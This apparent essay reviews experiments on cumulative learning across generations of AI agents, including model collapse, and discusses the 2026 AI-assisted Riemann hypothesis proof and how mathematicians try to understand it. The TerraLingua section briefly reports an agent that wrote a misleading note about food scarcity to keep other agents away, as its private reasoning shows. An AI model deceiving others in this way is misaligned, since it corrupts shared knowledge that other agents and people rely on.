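In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment that used no library, each generation of reinforcement-learning agents learned partly by watching the best agent of the previous generation. The agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in a hidden order, or find a short route through cities without seeing all their positions. New agents could watch their predecessor constantly at first, then less and less, until they had to act alone.

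Cook and colleagues required the last of G generations, each trained for T steps, to beat a single agent trained for G × T steps, a stricter test than improvement from one generation to the next. The chains passed even when every generation started with random weights. On the digit task, one round of learning from predecessors was enough to beat a lone agent trained for as long as five generations. On the route task it took two generations, and later generations improved much less.

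The chains of people described earlier did only as well as individuals who had enough time. The artificial chains did better than lone agents, partly because the lone agents learned badly. A neural network can become too fixed in what it learned first and stop improving early. Resetting part of a lone agent's network during training improved its performance on the digit task, even without a predecessor to watch, and combining resets with watching worked best. Starting afresh means years of schooling for people, but it helped these agents escape early habits.

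In another version, the weights stayed fixed and the agents kept what they learned in a short-term memory. They had first practised with a demonstrator that sometimes made mistakes. On the digit task, if the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents came to rely on copying, and later generations improved less. If it was too erratic, they never learned to use what others did.

### Notes from one player to the next

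Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, repeated the earlier video-game experiment with artificial players. Each player kept 20 candidate versions of a game's rules, written as small programs, and weighed them with Bayes' rule:

P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

Here P(experience | rules) measures how well the rules predict what happened in the game, and P(rules) is higher for simpler rules. A language model estimated P(advice | rules), the chance that someone who believed those rules would write the advice. The same model also turned each player's best guess at the rules into advice for the next player.

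Each chain had ten generations, and each player had two lives. In two of the ten games, the first player already did as well as possible. In the other eight, later generations scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined levels completed with speed of learning.

In two games, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In one, a single wrong push could make a level impossible to finish, so even a player who knew the rules might fail within two lives. In the other, players could survive either by eliminating attackers or by winning back damaged bases. A message that described only one strategy discouraged later players from trying the other. Colas and colleagues suggest that learning from several teachers might help.

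These chains preserved and improved partial knowledge, but they had 20 lives in total, and a typical lone player solved all ten games within ten lives. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chain can learn more than an individual.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared chains and individuals directly, using language models and 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. The layout changed with every life, so only knowledge of the rules was useful to the next player. Each world's rules fit into a 300-character note. With such a note, the model Liu used to test the worlds reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, and in 0.6% without one.

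One agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the chain, eight agents played one life each, and each inherited only a 300-character note from the agent before. All six models did worse in the chain. After eight generations, the chain had got about as far as the lone agent had after four lives, and it had lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit of keeping the history.

Liu then varied what the agents could see:

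- When each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives, the chain did as well as the lone agent. Changing agents therefore cost nothing.
- When the writer of each note could read the complete record but the next player still received only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where it was largest, at least with the stronger models. For one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes now contained 47% of the facts about a world instead of 24%.

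Most of the damage came from summarizing summaries. A clue may make sense only alongside something that happens three lives later, and by then it has been lost. Telling agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list barely helped. Stronger models had the same problem in harder worlds.

Human science has some protection against this because libraries keep the original papers. An author who wrote a textbook using only the previous textbook would be in the same position as Liu's agents.

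### A library that nobody checks

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents could build up a much larger library. Each run began with 20 language-model agents on a grid, where they had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 steps. They could also leave notes, which later agents could read, change, carry off or destroy. The agents' weights never changed, so any lasting knowledge had to be in the notes. The researchers ran each condition five times, for up to 3,000 steps:

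| Condition | What was different | Average duration in steps | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce food, readable notes | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Inert | Agents could write notes but not see them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Long memory | Agents saw their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Creative | Instructions encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food and a 20-step history | 419 | 3.70 |

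Another language model read the logs and judged which notes had drawn on which. In one core run, greetings led to ideas for joint projects, then to a procedure for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that used other agents' maps of food. The longest chain of notes, each drawing on the one before, averaged 175 notes in the core condition and 102 with abundant food. When agents could not see notes, these chains stayed short.

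The researchers conclude that notes accumulate when the population survives, agents can read one another's notes, and neither creativity nor a long personal history distracts them from staying alive. The creative agents wrote the most but neglected to find food and reproduce, so their populations soon died out.

This is good evidence that agents will build on notes they can read, but much weaker evidence that the notes improved. Core runs lasted four times as long as those with abundant food, which gave lines of descent more time to grow. The populations that survived longest could not read notes at all, so the library does not seem to have helped agents stay alive. The complexity score given to the notes measured features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, which can increase without a note becoming more useful.

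Agents could rely on a note that no one had checked. One agent left a note warning that there was little food in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it wanted to keep the others away. A scientific library also contains errors and occasional fraud, but referees and later experiments remove some of them.

### Learning a language without being able to invent it

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents could pass on a language of their own. Two language models had to treat a fictional alien. One could see its symptoms and the other could look up the treatment, so they had to exchange messages. With a budget of 2,000 characters, they succeeded easily in English. With 150, they usually ran out unless they invented a shorter way to write. GPT-5.4, for example, came to use "@L12gA" to mean a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting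 from the left.

Three leading commercial models developed such languages when they could discuss their performance between rounds. Two weaker open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, did not, and never succeeded on the small budget.

The researchers then replaced one member of an experienced pair with a newcomer. The newcomer saw up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. It could also ask its partner what a term meant. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. Some languages were much easier to learn than others. With one of GPT-5.4's languages, a pair with a newcomer succeeded in up to 97.0% of rounds, against 84.8% for the original pair. With one of Opus 4.7's, the figures were 54.5% and 93.9%.

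Llama also partly learned Sonnet 4.6's languages by watching. It did far worse than the stronger newcomers on average, but it improved with more examples, and some runs were fairly successful. So a weaker model could partly learn a language that it had shown no sign of being able to invent, much as the chimpanzees in Zambia did with their puzzle box.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture. But each newcomer joined a partner who already knew the language, and the new pair could not hold the discussions that had produced it. The experiment shows that a new learner can acquire a language from a partner, but it did not test whether later generations would improve it.

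### From shared memory into weights

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* describes models that share solutions through a common memory and also train on them. Four small models, each with one to four billion parameters, attempted mathematical problems. A solution entered the memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models also ranked accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity. Once 1,024 solutions had accumulated, each model trained on them and the cycle began again.

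Averaged over four tests of mathematics and science, the models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 percentage points. The study also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average score of the four models |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 41.5 |
| Complete system | 54.8 |
| No checking by other models | 37.8 |
| No training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| No ranking for quality | 47.8 |
| No shared memory | 49.6 |

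For these models, removing the training did more harm than removing the shared memory. But the parts work together, so the table can't show exactly how much each contributed.

Checking mattered most. Without it, the models ended up about four points worse than when they started, because they were learning one another's mistakes.

The benefit of having a community was smaller than the total gain. Other researchers had developed methods for training a single model on material it generates itself. Using the best of these methods for each model raised the average to about 50.4, an increase two-thirds as large as the whole group's.

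### Model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines *model collapse* as a decline in performance when developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. Errors are one cause, but a model can lose knowledge even if it never writes anything false.

Suppose that one sentence in every 1,000 uses a certain rare word. A new model trains on 1,000 of these sentences and reproduces exactly the frequencies it finds. The next model trains on 1,000 sentences from that one, and so on. The chance that the first sample does not contain the word at all is

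0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Once the word is gone, no later model can recover it. The chance of losing it rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer things, so repeated sampling still tends to remove unusual material first and make the output more uniform.

Fresh data can prevent this. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work showing that errors stay limited if developers keep adding to the old data instead of replacing it, or mix in enough real data. In the example, if the word appeared in the first 1,000 sentences, keeping those sentences in every later training set would stop it from vanishing completely.

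Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a verifier rejects poor output before each round of training. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. The digits degenerated badly without a verifier, but with one they became clearer, until they looked comparable to the output of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier added information that the generator lacked.

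They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that this kind of improvement has a limit. Over many rounds, the model moves towards what the verifier believes. Suppose the correct value is 10 and the verifier's beliefs centre on 11. A model that starts at 14 improves until it reaches 11, then stops. A model that starts at 8 improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it continues to 11. A stricter verifier changes only how fast the model reaches 11.

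Selecting which generated examples to keep can even speed up collapse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider organizations that can't pool their data, such as hospitals. If each keeps only the examples that resemble its own records, it throws out cases that are rare locally but important elsewhere. They prove that this makes variety disappear faster, and find that comparing examples with a reference built jointly by several organizations reduces the damage.

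Selecting generated data can be very effective when the verifier is good. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. A developer may therefore gain more from improving the verifier than from generating more text.

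Variety matters for human culture too. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) added AI use to Henrich's model. In the model, groups that let AI do most of the work led at first, but groups that used it only for suggestions, and so kept more variety, overtook them after 18 generations.

### Open-ended gain or a faster route to a plateau?

None of these experiments shows open-ended gain, and most could not have. Each video game has only four levels and Liu's worlds have only a few rules, so even a perfect chain would soon have nothing left to learn. Cook and colleagues come closest to showing that a chain can go beyond an individual, but their clearest comparisons cover only a few generations, and progress on the route task slowed after two.

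In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, scores rose from round to round and then levelled off, though a mixed group of models reached a higher plateau than groups of similar-sized models. *TerraLingua* has no maximum score, but it also does not measure whether later notes were more useful than earlier ones.

Progress may level off partly because each discovery adds to the number of things to try next. In the populations simulated in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025), progress soon slowed as the possibilities multiplied. Populations accumulated more discoveries when their members also learned how items were related in meaning, which helped them guess what was worth trying. Language models already have a lot of this kind of knowledge from human writing, so they might get further before they slow down.

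A convincing test would need a task with no known best result, many more generations, a lone agent with the same total computing power for comparison, and a verifier that could recognize results better than any it had seen. Yi and colleagues' limit applies to a verifier that compares each output with its own beliefs about the answer. A proof checker instead accepts any valid proof, including one of a theorem nobody had thought of, so it does not pull a model back towards what is already known. In mathematics, a community of agents could therefore keep learning as long as it kept finding new proofs. When agents have to judge an essay or decide which research question matters, they are much more likely to stop learning at the limits of the judge.

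## Can people still absorb what machines discover?

A computer can confirm a proof that nobody understands. This used to matter less, because the people who found a proof generally understood it and could explain it to colleagues, even if they wrote it up badly. In 2026 AI systems began proving famous conjectures, sometimes with arguments that the mathematicians working with them had not mastered. People who distill this work now have to start from results that no one has fully thought through.

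### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many prime numbers are below any number x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x, so for the primes below a trillion it is off by about a million at most. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one vertical line in the complex plane.

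On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization of it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument. Jay (2026) reported in the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the 175,187 files contained any comments. Alpöge dated the first steps of the argument to 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement, and admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

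Checking the proof took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the files, two tools confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier one, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. The document expresses full confidence in the result and leaves other mathematicians to explain the proof.

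People read much more slowly than this. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours.

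Volunteers also began to map the machine proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to x never rises much above √x, at least over some very long stretches of numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the sum would break that bound. So there are no zeros to the right.
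3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which relies on chains of theta lifts. Each lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For the primes below x, each chain has about √x lifts, or about a million when x is a trillion.

### Two weeks of shortening and explaining

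Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6%, and the rest built the tools it needed, including whole theories that Lean's library lacked.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite he had produced with colleagues and Claude. It came in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original and passed every check.

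The rewrite made the proof short enough to read, at least in principle. At one line every five seconds, the original would take nearly 12 working years to read and the compact edition about 106 hours. But understanding a line takes far longer than reading it, and at five minutes a line, even the compact edition would take more than three years of full-time work.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement, written with the help of three AI systems. A day later it had grown to 265 pages. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of them outright, and Rubinstein describes it as a work in progress.

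On 2 December Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter derivation that draws on both Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewrite. She samples the sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that this is enough to detect a misplaced zero. But she warns in the abstract that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound the argument needs.

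| Version | Length | What a reader would find |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | about 17 million lines | Complete, with almost no comments |
| Readable Lean edition | about 300,000 lines | Complete, with notes and a guide to the files |
| Compact Lean edition | about 76,000 lines | Complete, but written to be as short as possible |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | An explanation that leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved |
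| Holtz's paper | a short derivation | An explanation that leaves out the main arithmetic bound |

The complete versions are all computer code, and both written explanations leave the hardest step unproved. That is still fast progress for less than two weeks. Teaching has also begun. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

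A written version might not be impossibly long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave a figure of more than 250,000 pages, but that he later called it a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. Jay used the larger figure to estimate that the compact edition would fill a little under 1,300 pages, and the same calculation with the smaller figure gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of the compact edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

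### Results that people absorbed faster

Other machine results have been easier to understand. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. An AI system proved it before Alpöge's announcement, and by 19 October human experts had worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Quanta presented this as an exception among recent AI proofs.

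The same day, the mathematician Terence Tao posted a sketch of a proof that rules out Siegel zeros, another kind of misplaced zero. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026), he invited readers to use AI to explore such arguments through an older, related problem, with the aim of improving human understanding instead of replacing it.

In October OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large matrices (grids of numbers). It multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, while the method taught in school takes n³. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers had re-proved the result by late November, and that on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method could do better.

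How much a reader needs to know beforehand may explain some of the difference. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that it apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, though he warns that he is not a mathematician. If both are right, specialists already understand many of the pieces, but few people know enough of them to follow the whole argument. This is another example of the burden of knowledge, though here the discoverer did not need to have all of that knowledge.

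A proof is also easier to absorb if someone has written it for people. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. He considers the Riemann proof the least digested and a result about idealized fluids the most. Alpöge and two other mathematicians had written up the fluids result in readable form, with heavy help from AI.

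But a readable text can be misleading, even when it comes with a checked proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the written proof OpenAI released for its earlier result about fluid flow did not correspond to the Lean proof. A successful check of the Lean proof was therefore no evidence that the written one was correct.

### What chess and Go players learned from machines

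Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians who worked on the fluid equations, called the events of 2026 "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him and asks whether AI will "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Players of both games have had superhuman programs for years, so we can see how much the players have learned from the programs.

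In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas taken directly from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse ones. They kept only the patterns that helped a second AI system choose better moves and that human games did not already contain. They then found chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

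Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these positions unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. So the best human players could learn something from the program that human games had not taught them, without any explanation in words. With only four players, though, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with that type of puzzle. The researchers had also kept only concepts that another system could learn, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

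Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They simulated 58 billion game patterns with a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried moves that nobody had played before more often, and those moves were more likely to be good.

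This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that doesn't explain itself. It is weaker evidence that they understand what they learned, because a player can copy a strong opening without knowing why it works. Go players can also try any move and see at once how the program rates it. Readers of the Riemann proof get less help, because changing a line of a Lean proof shows them only whether it still compiles.

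### Does a proof need to be understood?

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks that mathematicians produce understanding and that theorems are mainly a sign of it. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he describes one of his best theorems, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state. The definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, but he owes his reputation to a proof of a well-known conjecture that used one of them. Mathematicians reward proofs because they are easy to recognize, and this worked reasonably well as long as nobody could get a proof without the understanding.

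Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so the Lean files don't count as one. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The theorem is true whatever we call the files, and mathematicians can already use it. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that mathematicians have been working out its consequences for a century, and that these now all hold without any assumption.

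András Juhász of Oxford defends the value of such results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He thinks the aim of mathematics is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He compares mathematicians who want to reserve certain problems for people to cancer researchers who refuse to use AI to find a cure because they value the experience of running experiments. The comparison is a strong argument against banning AI from the search, but it is less helpful on whether anyone needs to understand the result, since a drug can cure a patient even if nobody knows how it works. Juhász assumes that the AI produces a proof people can read, and Alpöge's release a month later did not include one.

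The most convincing position is between these two. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, grants that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof explains nothing. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he would consider the work unfinished.

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how programmers understand programs, proposes judging how comprehensible a proof is mainly by its length, given a shared library of concepts the reader already knows (*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, 2026). An AI system could then search for shorter versions by replacing repeated patterns with new definitions, and the best definitions might be useful elsewhere. Letovsky allows that other criteria may matter, and Sernau's two editions suggest they do, since the edition meant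 for readers is about four times as long as the shorter one.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, has a stricter test. He told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to reproduce the result from the idea. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows it is wrong without calculating, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. Neither Rubinstein's guide nor Holtz's paper would let a reader rebuild the arithmetic step of the Riemann proof from the idea behind it.

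### Finding, explaining or learning?

For results like these, explaining a proof is now slower than finding or checking it. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years, the checks took a day, and Sernau's rewrite appeared four days later. The explanation was still incomplete in early December.

The backlog is also growing. According to Torres, OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results in 719 documents. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which ideas are new and to explain them well, and that OpenAI neglected this duty. If explaining each result took one mathematician three months, explaining all of them would take 93 years.

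Few people have much reason to do that work. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving original explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally received. Thurston wanted something similar in the 1990s, when the backlog came from human mathematicians. The problem is more serious now that machines can add to the backlog much faster than people can clear it.

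AI systems may clear much of it themselves, and they already helped with both Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide. Idrissi is unimpressed with their explanations so far, which he says spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. But nothing in the evidence suggests this weakness is permanent, and few people expected a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 either. Zador notes that only five weeks before it appeared, Tao said AI still couldn't touch the problem.

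So explaining is the bottleneck for now, and learning will probably be the next one. The chess and Go players show that experts can learn from machines when they have well-chosen examples and quick feedback. A good explanation would make the proof much easier to learn, but students would still need to know a great deal of number theory first. AI tutors might shorten that preparation, though each student would still have to go through it.
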